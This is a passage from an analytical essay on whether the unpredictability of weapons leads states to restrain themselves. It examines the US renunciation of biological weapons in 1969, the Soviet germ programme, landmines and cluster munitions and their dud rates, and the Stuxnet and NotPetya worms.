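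Tucker is persuasive about the clouds but less so about the diseases. The simulant trials were good evidence of how far a cloud would drift and how many people would inhale it. They could not show how many would fall ill, or how soon, and no trial could safely show what would happen if an infection took hold in wild animals. The stockpile included Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people. An attack with it could have started an outbreak well outside the cloud, even though patients do not normally infect each other.

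### The review

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one the following month.

The president's science advisers found biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable. They also feared that a released microbe might mutate, or settle in wild animals and keep infecting people long after the war. They recommended that the United States renounce the weapons and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's chief science adviser, endorsed the recommendation in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October.

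Within the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep both lethal and incapacitating germ weapons, while the office of the secretary of defence recommended research for defence only. The State Department and the other agencies in the review agreed with the secretary's office. The final interagency report, reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), lists uncertain control as an argument against lethal agents. But a footnote adds that the tests suggested users could control the agents in anything short of a strategic attack, meaning roughly an attack on cities or other targets deep inside enemy territory. Both assessments may have been right, since a cloud meant for one island is easier to confine than one meant for a whole region.

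Staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, wrote a summary for a meeting on 30 October. They called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even within a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. They also thought that lethal agents would add little to an all-out nuclear war and would come too late as retaliation, because the United States would have to detect the enemy's attack, deliver its own and then wait for people to fall ill. The staff therefore concluded that lethal agents had no clear military use. They thought that non-lethal agents might give an advantage, but only to a country that struck first against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate.

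Kissinger questioned officials about this at the meeting, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the United States might want biological as well as nuclear weapons, depending on how much destruction it wanted to cause, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that "the population could be prepared", but the minutes do not record how.

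Vincent McRae of the White House science office doubted that the armed forces would choose germs except in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. He thought a good incapacitating chemical would be more useful, since it would act quickly, have a predictable effect and not be contagious. This is very close to the first premise of the predictability argument, but McRae was a civilian scientist, and the admiral was defending the weapons.

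### The council meeting of 18 November

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the case for the stockpile to Nixon and the full council on 18 November. He said its main value was as a deterrent. The stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could begin production in thirty days, but if it closed, reactivating it would take two to three years. The chiefs wanted to keep both the stockpile and the option to make more.

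DuBridge answered that a disease might take two weeks to incubate and the United States another two weeks to retaliate. He added that "we don't know how it spreads" and that he was unsure about possible epidemics. Wheeler then gave way, saying that the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme. Kissinger remarked that the incapacitating agents in stock were "lethal to anyone without two nurses". Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them.

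The National Security Council issued Nixon's decision a week later as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The memorandum confined biological work to defensive research, although scientists could still study offensive uses as far as necessary to design defences. The United States also promised not to use incapacitating chemicals first, as it had already promised for lethal ones, but kept its chemical weapons for retaliation.

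The restraint therefore came from civilians, and the officers were the last to accept it. It is hard to tell how much the officers wanted the weapons. Vannoy admitted that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents, and Kissinger called the programme's low priority a form of "tacit arms control". In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger for years, attributes the chiefs' position to their dislike of the precedent of giving up anything. He says they would probably have objected to a ban on fly swatters. The armed forces had neglected germ weapons, which fits the predictability argument, but they did not volunteer to give them up.

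### Other reasons to renounce

Nixon's nuclear weapons alone may have made germ weapons dispensable. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Churchill's decision in 1944 supports this explanation. He had no atomic bomb, and he ordered anthrax weapons even though he had less reason than Nixon to think that anyone could control them. In terms of the decision rule, the value of germ weapons had probably not fallen much between 1944 and 1969, but the best alternative had become far more powerful.

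Meselson's main argument concerned the spread of biological weapons to other countries. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, he asked why the United States made anthrax, and an officer told him that it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than the nuclear bomb. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because a rich country with nuclear weapons gains nothing from showing poorer ones how to kill on the same scale for much less money. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. Tucker suggests that Nixon deliberately misled other governments by signalling that biological weapons had little military use, when the secret trials had shown the opposite. On this reading, Nixon stressed unpredictability partly to discourage other countries from acquiring them.

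Another motive was to protect the chemical arsenal. On 13 March 1968 an aircraft testing the nerve agent VX at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah released some of it too high, and the wind carried it into a valley where sheep were grazing. Tucker puts the number of dead sheep at 3,000, while other counts exceed 6,000. The accident did not involve germs, but it and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew attention to chemical and biological weapons together. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a staff meeting in the summer of 1969 at which Laird wanted to drop the term "CBW" because it lumped the two programmes together. In November he told the council that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He had decided to separate the two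 well before the review reached its findings about how germs behave.

Political credibility can explain why Nixon gave up toxins, but unpredictability cannot. Toxins do not reproduce, mutate or pass from person to person, so the fear of epidemics does not apply to them. Nixon's statement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, while Kissinger proposed to ban those made by living organisms and allow those made by chemists. In February 1970 Nixon renounced both kinds. According to Meselson, Kissinger explained that the president cared only about a passage on his own credibility, which quoted a newspaper's question about how he could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson was recalling, more than fifty years later, a decision for which he takes some credit.

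The record suggests that unpredictability was a real but secondary reason for the renunciation that became the main public one. Officials raised it in secret, when they had no public to persuade, and it was one of three grounds on which the council staff judged lethal germs useless. The other two, the existence of nuclear weapons and the delay before germs take effect, would probably have led to the same conclusion, since even a perfectly predictable disease with a two-week incubation period would have been a poor way to retaliate.

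### The Soviet programme

The British draft treaty that Nixon endorsed grew into the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, now almost 190 states, may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and they must destroy any weapons they have. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. American officials knew in 1969 that this would be a problem. Vannoy told Kissinger that without on-site inspections the United States had no ability to detect production. The United States joined anyway, and its belief that it was giving up little made the decision easier.

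The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature, and then expanded its offensive programme. In New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a former American official recalls that Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the offensive work had never stopped. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, which the Soviet government founded in 1973–74 and presented as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the work in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). By his account, Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its height. Together with the army's own institutes, it prepared anthrax, tularaemia, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus for use as weapons. Its scientists also bred antibiotic-resistant strains.

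Plague and smallpox are contagious, so they carry the danger that Nixon described. Alibek says that Soviet planners dealt with it by reserving contagious agents for strategic attacks on distant countries, above all the United States, and assigning agents that do not spread between people to targets nearer Soviet troops. An epidemic that spread beyond the original target would then do more damage to the enemy, so the planners saw an advantage in the same spread that Nixon gave as a reason for renunciation. Distance would not have kept smallpox out of the Soviet Union forever, but it would have allowed some time to vaccinate people and close borders. Outsiders have been unable to confirm parts of Alibek's account, particularly his claims about putting germs in long-range missiles.

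Soviet planners had evidence of how such precautions could fail. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. A retired Soviet general said thirty years later that the virus came from a weapons test on an island and had infected a woman aboard a passing research ship. The authorities sealed off the town and vaccinated almost 50,000 people.

The worst known accident happened on 2 April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, when a military plant released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Alibek heard from a scientist who had worked there that the true figure was 105. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

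Meselson led a team to the city that year and found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant. Livestock died along the same line up to fifty kilometres away. The strip matched the wind records for the day of the release, which supports Tucker's view that the path of a cloud is largely predictable for anyone who knows the weather. The wind happened to be blowing away from the city centre. The timing of the illness was much less regular, and some people did not fall ill until about six weeks after the release.

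After blowback killed dozens of Soviet citizens, the government's main change to the programme was to move anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan. Alibek took charge of the plant, which was designed to make hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime.

The Soviet Union's continued biological weapons programme is hard to reconcile with the claim that unpredictability by itself produces restraint. The Soviet Union faced the same biology as the United States and suffered worse accidents. It also had nuclear weapons, so the availability of an alternative does not explain the difference either. Suspicion probably explains part of it. Wampler notes that the CIA kept a secret store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order, and that Soviet officials suspected the American programme had never ended. Politics probably mattered as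 well. Meselson could lobby senators and write papers for Kissinger, and Laird had to worry about newspapers and Congress. Soviet critics, if there were any, had no comparable way to object to a secret programme.

The Soviet Union is not known to have used its biological weapons in war. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them, although it had used gas against Iran only a few years earlier. States have therefore been much more restrained in using biological weapons than in acquiring them. Fear of retaliation may explain the restraint in use as well as unpredictability does, since Iraq's enemies in 1991 had nuclear weapons and Iran had not.

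### Suspected programmes today

The US State Department assessed in its 2025 compliance report that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It was less certain about China, which it suspects of research with possible uses in weapons, and it could not confirm that China's older programme had ended. It also judged that Iran had not abandoned its intention to do research for offensive purposes. All four governments deny having such programmes. The Convention has no inspectors, so outsiders have no routine way to check the accusations or the denials.

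Russia has made its own accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. The public versions of the American assessments give few details about which agents Russia or North Korea may be working on, so they do not show whether either country prefers diseases it could hope to contain.

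## Mines and cluster munitions

Mines are the oldest weapons that strike without any human decision at the moment of attack. In some ways they are far more predictable than gas or germs. The blast reaches only a short distance, and the trigger is simple. A contact mine at sea explodes when a ship bumps it, and most antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them. But whoever lays a mine cannot know who will set it off, or whether that will happen during the war or thirty years later. Cluster munitions create a similar danger by accident. These shells, rockets or bombs open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode can lie on the ground for decades until somebody touches them.

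### Sea mines and the Hague Convention of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur, a Russian naval base on the Chinese coast. Mines sank the Russian flagship in April 1904 and two Japanese battleships on a single day in May. Both navies kept using mines even though they could harm the side that laid them. Within days of the war's outbreak, the Russian minelayer *Yenisei* sank on one of its own mines, and the cruiser *Boyarin*, which went to investigate, struck another.

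Many mines broke loose from their anchors and drifted into waters that merchant ships and fishing boats used. China was neutral in the war, but its delegation told the 1907 Hague peace conference that drifting mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, which prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

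The rules had large gaps. Governments with older mines had to convert them as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline. It also prohibited mining an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of stopping merchant ships, but a navy could evade this ban by naming any other purpose. The convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since.

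On 5 August 1914, Britain's first full day at war, a German ship laid mines in the open sea off Suffolk. The British cruiser *Amphion* hit the mines and sank the next morning, and the dead included German sailors whom its crew had rescued from the minelayer. Britain cited German minelaying when it declared the whole North Sea a military area that November. By 1918 the British and American navies were laying a barrier of about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to trap submarines. The convention influenced the customary law on sea mines but did little to restrain the navies of its time.

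### Timers, batteries and maps

The one-hour rule was meant to make mines safer by limiting how long they stay dangerous. Modern land mines can have a self-destruct timer that blows them up after a set period. If the timer fails, they can still self-deactivate. The fuze needs electricity, so the mine can no longer fire once its battery runs down, although the explosive remains. Armies can also record where they lay mines, so that the danger is confined to known places. Maps work best for mines that soldiers bury by hand, because a crew that scatters mines from an aircraft knows only roughly where each one lands.

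In 1996 states added the Amended Mines Protocol to the CCW. It requires at least 90 per cent of antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. American officials say their mines do far better, with a 6 in 1 million chance that a mine stays active beyond its set time, the Washington Times (2020) reported. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, objects that the United States last made such mines in 1997, and that the failure rates of weapons this old are unpredictable and often unknown.

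American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At a rate of 6 in 1 million, fewer than one would be expected to stay active, while the Protocol's limit would allow about 118.

Armies have a military reason to want mines that expire, since they may need to cross the ground later. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that some commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to use even self-destructing mines because they feared killing their own troops and slowing their own advance. These fears are good evidence for the predictability argument. But a timer does not change who can set off a mine while it is active, so a child who steps on it is in as much danger as a soldier.

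### The one per cent standard

Bomblets that fail to explode make cluster munitions less reliable and act as mines against anyone who later walks through the area. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 to 27 million unexploded bomblets remained in Laos after American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. Duds also endanger advancing troops, and in the Gulf War they killed or injured roughly 80 Americans.

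In January 2001 the Pentagon decided to stop buying cluster munitions with a dud rate of 1 per cent or more. The rule exempted existing stocks and took full effect only in the 2006 budget, according to Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock*. A Pentagon report that Human Rights Watch examined put those stocks at 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728.5 million bomblets, and artillery cluster munitions made up more than 80 per cent of the army's fire support capability.

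In 2008 the Pentagon went further, ruling that after 2018 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, and that no commander could waive the rule. The armed forces had ten years to find replacements but, as The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster* explains, had difficulty meeting both the humanitarian standard and their operational needs.

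Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take effect. Commanders may now use the older munitions in extreme situations, and the armed forces may keep them until they have enough better ones. New purchases must still meet the 1 per cent standard or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. In his memorandum, Shanahan blamed underinvestment in replacements and warned against losing a competitive advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. He also said the weapons might be necessary in a war with North Korea.

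### How many duds a barrage leaves

In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine 155 mm artillery shells filled with bomblets. The Pentagon said it would send only shells with a tested dud rate of 2.35 per cent or less. The *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had previously put the dud rate of the older bomblets in these shells at 14 per cent or more.

One common type of shell holds 72 bomblets, so 1,000 shells scatter 72,000. Multiplying that total by the dud rate gives the number left unexploded on the ground.

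| Dud rate | Origin of the figure | Duds from 1,000 shells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | American standard of 2001 and 2008 | 720 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon's limit for shells sent to Ukraine | 1,692 |
| 14% | Earlier Pentagon figure | 10,080 |
| 30% | Highest rate that clearance specialists frequently report | 21,600 |

A dud rate of 14 per cent instead of 2.35 per cent matters little to the gunner, who could get the same number of explosions by firing about 135 extra shells per thousand. But it leaves the people who live there with about six times as many duds, or nearly seven times as many if the gunner fires the extra shells.

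The Congressional Research Service reports a similar disagreement about American stocks in general, with some manufacturers claiming failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent and clearance specialists frequently reporting 10 to 30 per cent. The rate depends partly on conditions that a test range may not reproduce, such as mud, trees, cold and the age of the bomblets. After the 2006 war in southern Lebanon, investigators working with Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance organisation, estimated that roughly 10 per cent of one type of Israeli bomblet had failed, although it had a self-destruct device that was supposed to keep duds below 1 per cent.

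Ukraine promised not to fire the American shells into cities and to record where it used them, which should make clearance easier. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. If each held 72 bomblets, they would leave about 85,000 duds at a dud rate of 2.35 per cent and about 500,000 at 14 per cent.

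Most of the people recently killed or injured by cluster munitions were hit during attacks, so a lower dud rate would not have prevented those casualties. In 2025 the monitors recorded 1,063 casualties worldwide, 946 from attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar and 117 from unexploded bomblets. The count is incomplete, and the duds may go on killing people for decades. But even a perfectly reliable cluster munition would scatter its explosions over a wide area.

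### The bans of 1997 and 2008

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It does not cover mines designed for vehicles. Because the treaty defines antipersonnel mines by their trigger, as mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, armies may still use the same explosive if a soldier decides when to set it off by remote control.

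Many governments gave up antipersonnel mines believing they were losing little. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found that the mines had seldom made a decisive difference and had often harmed the armies that laid them. The United States stayed out of the treaty because it wanted an exception for Korea, where mines help protect the South against a large army close to Seoul. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have long land borders to defend, also stayed out.

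States also discussed cluster munitions first under the CCW, where any government could block agreement. Norway and others lost patience, negotiated separately, and agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. The convention exempts some munitions with a few submunitions, if each can detect and attack a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. The negotiators treated a weapon that finds its own target as less indiscriminate than one that scatters bomblets blindly.

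The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Egypt, India and Pakistan took no part in the talks. American officials argued that cluster munitions made up as much as half of some units' tactical artillery and rocket fire. They said that without cluster munitions, most armies would fire larger barrages of ordinary shells and probably destroy more infrastructure. That may be right for a single barrage, but the comparison leaves out the years of clearance afterwards.

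The convention now has 112 full members, and 42 of them have destroyed a total of 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. The countries that used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Thailand, had never joined.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, after its parliament voted 103 to one to withdraw. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reports that the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said that such conventions matter when all countries keep to them, and that Russia did not. According to the ICRC, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

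Less than two weeks after that withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) said that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. The ministers wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". They promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war, but did not argue that mines had become safer or more precise. Finland followed, giving similar reasons. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

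The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and that Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028. Ukraine has not left the Mine Ban Treaty, but it declared that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, and it makes and uses mines, including some that are 3D-printed or dropped from drones. The other members rejected the suspension. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not allow a country to withdraw during an armed conflict.

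Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that the new mines will be much use. She thinks governments want to show voters that they are doing something, and asks how mines could protect anyone from drones. Mines cannot stop a drone, but they can slow soldiers and vehicles. Dense Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, and Polish and Finnish planners are preparing to defend long borders against a larger army.

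### American landmine policy

The United States has changed its policy on antipersonnel mines with almost every recent president. In 2020, Donald Trump's first administration allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere. Joe Biden restricted the use of mines to Korea in 2022, but agreed in late 2024 to send some to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, cancelled Biden's restrictions.

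The interim policy from the Department of War (2025) sets no geographic limits on the use of mines and allows regional commanders to approve it in major wars or other exceptional circumstances. Its military rationale is that mines steer an enemy into places where American fire can concentrate, protect units' flanks, and save soldiers and ammunition. But it still forbids mines that could stay active indefinitely. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. Hegseth also told the services to consider buying systems that soldiers can switch on and off remotely.

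In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, photographs from near the city of Shiraz appeared to show American antivehicle mines in residential areas. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026) cites reports that one of the mines killed a man who picked it up beside his car. The United States was the only country in the war known to own such mines, which destroy themselves after hours, days or weeks. In May the US Army tested a driverless truck that laid two minefields without human assistance, according to Army Times' *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (2026). The truck can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres.

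### Restraint when civilians bear most of the danger

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Of these people, 84 per cent were civilians, and half of the civilians were children. An army can map its own minefields and steer its troops around them, so *q* in the decision rule is usually low, and most of the remaining danger falls under *C*.

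Poland and Finland have good reason to set *w* high, because they expect to lay mines on their own soil, where the victims would largely be their own citizens. The mines have not become more dangerous since both countries joined the treaty in 2012, but *B*, the value their governments place on anything that might slow a Russian invasion, has risen. A rising threat can therefore end restraint even where a government has good reason to care about the victims.

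Norway also borders Russia but remains in both treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined recently during a conflict. The states that left did so openly and through the legal procedure, which suggests they still care about being seen to obey the law. But few members have faced a large invasion, and Ukraine, which has, uses mines in violation of the treaty.

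American policy offers a better test of the predictability argument, because the United States gave up long-lived mines but kept cluster munitions that leave many duds. It has continued to rule out long-lived mines through several changes of president. These mines would hinder an army that expects to advance, and self-destructing mines can serve most of the same purposes, so American forces lose little by giving them up. There was also humanitarian pressure to do so, which makes it hard to say how much of the restraint came from self-interest. The 2008 limit on duds would have protected American troops as well as civilians, but it would also have forced the armed forces to give up most of a huge arsenal before they had a replacement, and the Pentagon abandoned it before it took effect.

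## Self-spreading computer code

A worm is a harmful program that copies itself from one computer to another. Whoever releases it cannot track all the copies and usually cannot recall them, and some may spread back to the country that released the worm. Most worms used for sabotage have one part that spreads and another, the payload, that does the damage. Designers can limit the two parts separately, which the makers of a germ weapon cannot do.

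The United States and Israel aimed the Stuxnet worm at an Iranian nuclear plant. It reached about 100,000 computers, but nobody has reported that it broke machinery anywhere else. By contrast, NotPetya, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, destroyed data in dozens of countries at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the attackers needed code that could travel on a device such as an engineer's memory stick and find its target without further instructions. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) described the operation based on interviews with anonymous officials. The Americans tested the worm on centrifuges of the type Iran used, some of which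 Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. The first attacks broke centrifuges in 2008, and the Iranians could not work out why.

The designers tightly limited the payload, which altered industrial equipment only where it found a particular set-up. On other computers, the worm did little except copy itself. The designers also put some limits on its spread. A copy on a memory stick erased itself after infecting three computers, and the worm would stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* infers from this and other dates in the code that the attackers planned to replace or retire the worm by then. The expiry date was three years after that version was first released, whereas American landmines must destroy themselves within 30 days.

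The limits on spreading became looser over time. An early version could spread in only one way and stopped spreading in July 2009. Later versions could spread in more ways, which made them more likely to reach the plant but also harder to contain. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. It could count only machines that had contacted the attackers' servers, so the true number was probably higher.

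In the summer of 2010, officials told Barack Obama that the Stuxnet worm had escaped because of a programming error. They said it had infected an engineer's computer at Natanz and begun copying itself around the world when the engineer connected to the internet. Symantec's evidence suggests that the escape was less accidental. Each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The first infections dated from June 2009, a year before the briefing, and the worm had since spread to the organisations' business partners. Symantec thought the attackers might have accepted this "collateral damage" as necessary to reach their target. The attackers may have expected some spread and been surprised only by how far it went.

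Obama asked whether to shut the operation down and whether the code could do damage outside the plant. His advisers gave hedged answers. He decided to continue, and within a week a new version had disabled almost 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. Obama feared that if the operation failed, Israel would bomb the plant and start a wider war. In terms of the decision rule, his best alternative was very poor, so he went ahead without knowing where the worm would end up.

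The limits on the worm's payload are weaker evidence of concern for other people's computers than they may seem, because secrecy called for the same limits. The attackers needed to stay hidden to keep breaking centrifuges, and a worm that broke machines at random would have attracted attention much sooner.

An older worm, fast16, also had a narrow target. In 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne traced it to 2005, when someone, probably in the United States, wrote it to corrupt the results of three engineering programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that it would not start if it found certain security software, which protected the attackers rather than bystanders. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), think the attackers let it spread within a facility so that computers throughout the site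 would produce the same wrong results. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would then have found no discrepancy.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday. The attackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. It displayed a ransom demand, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that victims had no way to pay and recover their files. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, concludes that the ransom was most likely a cover for an attempt to damage Ukraine's economy.

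The worm disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro in Ukraine, and took radiation monitors at Chernobyl offline. It also spread abroad through company networks, because foreign firms' Ukrainian offices often shared a network with their offices elsewhere. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, lists victims including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the French building materials group Saint-Gobain, a port in Mumbai, and Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer.

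The attackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine by releasing it through Ukrainian software. By one count, 75 per cent of infections were there, a larger share than Iran had of Stuxnet's. The two counts used different methods, but they suggest that Stuxnet was no better contained geographically. NotPetya did far more harm abroad because its payload had no limits comparable to Stuxnet's, and made data unreadable on ordinary office computers, whoever owned them.

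The Moscow Times' *Britain Says Russian Military Behind NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018) put the damage from NotPetya at $900 million, but the White House later estimated more than $10 billion. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, used company reports and insurance data to break down the $10 billion in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

| Who bore the loss | Estimated loss | Share of $10 billion |
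|---|---|---|
| Merck | $1.7 billion | 17% |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion | 13% |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $1 billion | 10% |
| Ukraine | up to $560 million | 6% |
| Maersk | $300 million | 3% |
| Russia | about $245 million | 2% |
| Not traced to a victim | about $4.9 billion | 49% |

The Russian figure is largely guesswork. Johansmeyer started from the losses at Maersk and Merck, which were between 0.65 and 1 per cent of a year's revenue. Rosneft and Sberbank, a large Russian bank, would have lost at least $880 million at the same rates. But both had kept operating, so he took a fifth of that sum, a fraction he admits is arbitrary. He then added an allowance for about 18 other Russian victims. The Ukrainian figure may be too low, because small firms do not publish their losses. The Council on Foreign Relations expected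 the true costs to be much higher than reported, particularly in the countries around Russia.

Even so, the blowback would be serious only if the estimate were far too low. Johansmeyer calculates that three times the estimated damage would still have been less than 0.05 per cent of Russia's annual output. Ukraine lost $560 million, about 0.5 per cent of its output. In the decision rule, *q* was high, since the worm did come back, but *H* was small.

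When Ukraine blamed Russia for the attack, the Russian government used the blowback to support its denial, pointing out that Russian computers had been infected too (Fortune, 2018). In February 2018 Britain and the United States formally blamed the Russian military, and the British Foreign Office criticised the worm's "indiscriminate design". The CCDCOE records no further public measures by the victims, although the United States imposed sanctions that cited the attack and, in 2020, charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Johansmeyer concludes that the damage was too small to change Russia's calculations.

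The attackers may have expected the worm to stay mostly within Ukraine, or they may have known that it would spread abroad and not cared, which would mean a low *w*. In either case, the difficulty of predicting its spread did not stop them from releasing it.

### Operations that officials held back

American officials have sometimes dropped a cyberattack because they could not foresee its side effects. Markoff and Shanker (2009) reported in *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare* that in 2003 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies planned to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the invasion of Iraq. A former Pentagon official was confident it would have worked. But members of the Bush administration feared that the disruption would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States, and they never approved the plan. The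 danger was similar to that of a worm, because the banks' own connections could have carried the damage abroad, though there is no sign that the plan involved one.

The same administration approved an attack on Iraq's communications, which temporarily disrupted telephone service in neighbouring countries. Officials considered this disruption acceptable. In the late 1990s, an American attack on a Serbian telephone network had accidentally disrupted the Intelsat satellite system for several days. The government dropped the plan that might have harmed the American economy and went ahead with the one that affected Iraq's neighbours. This choice fits the predictability argument's premise about danger to the user, but a banking crisis would also have been much worse than a few days of bad telephone service.

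There were reasons for caution besides fear of side effects. eWeek's *Cyber-War Tools Still on the Shelf* reported doubts that an attack on Iraqi banks or communications could be precise enough, and worries that damaged networks would hamper American forces after the war and that Iraq's sympathisers would retaliate. Obama repeatedly warned aides about overusing cyberweapons, and Sanger observed that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's. American officials therefore had more reason than most to worry about blowback and retaliation.

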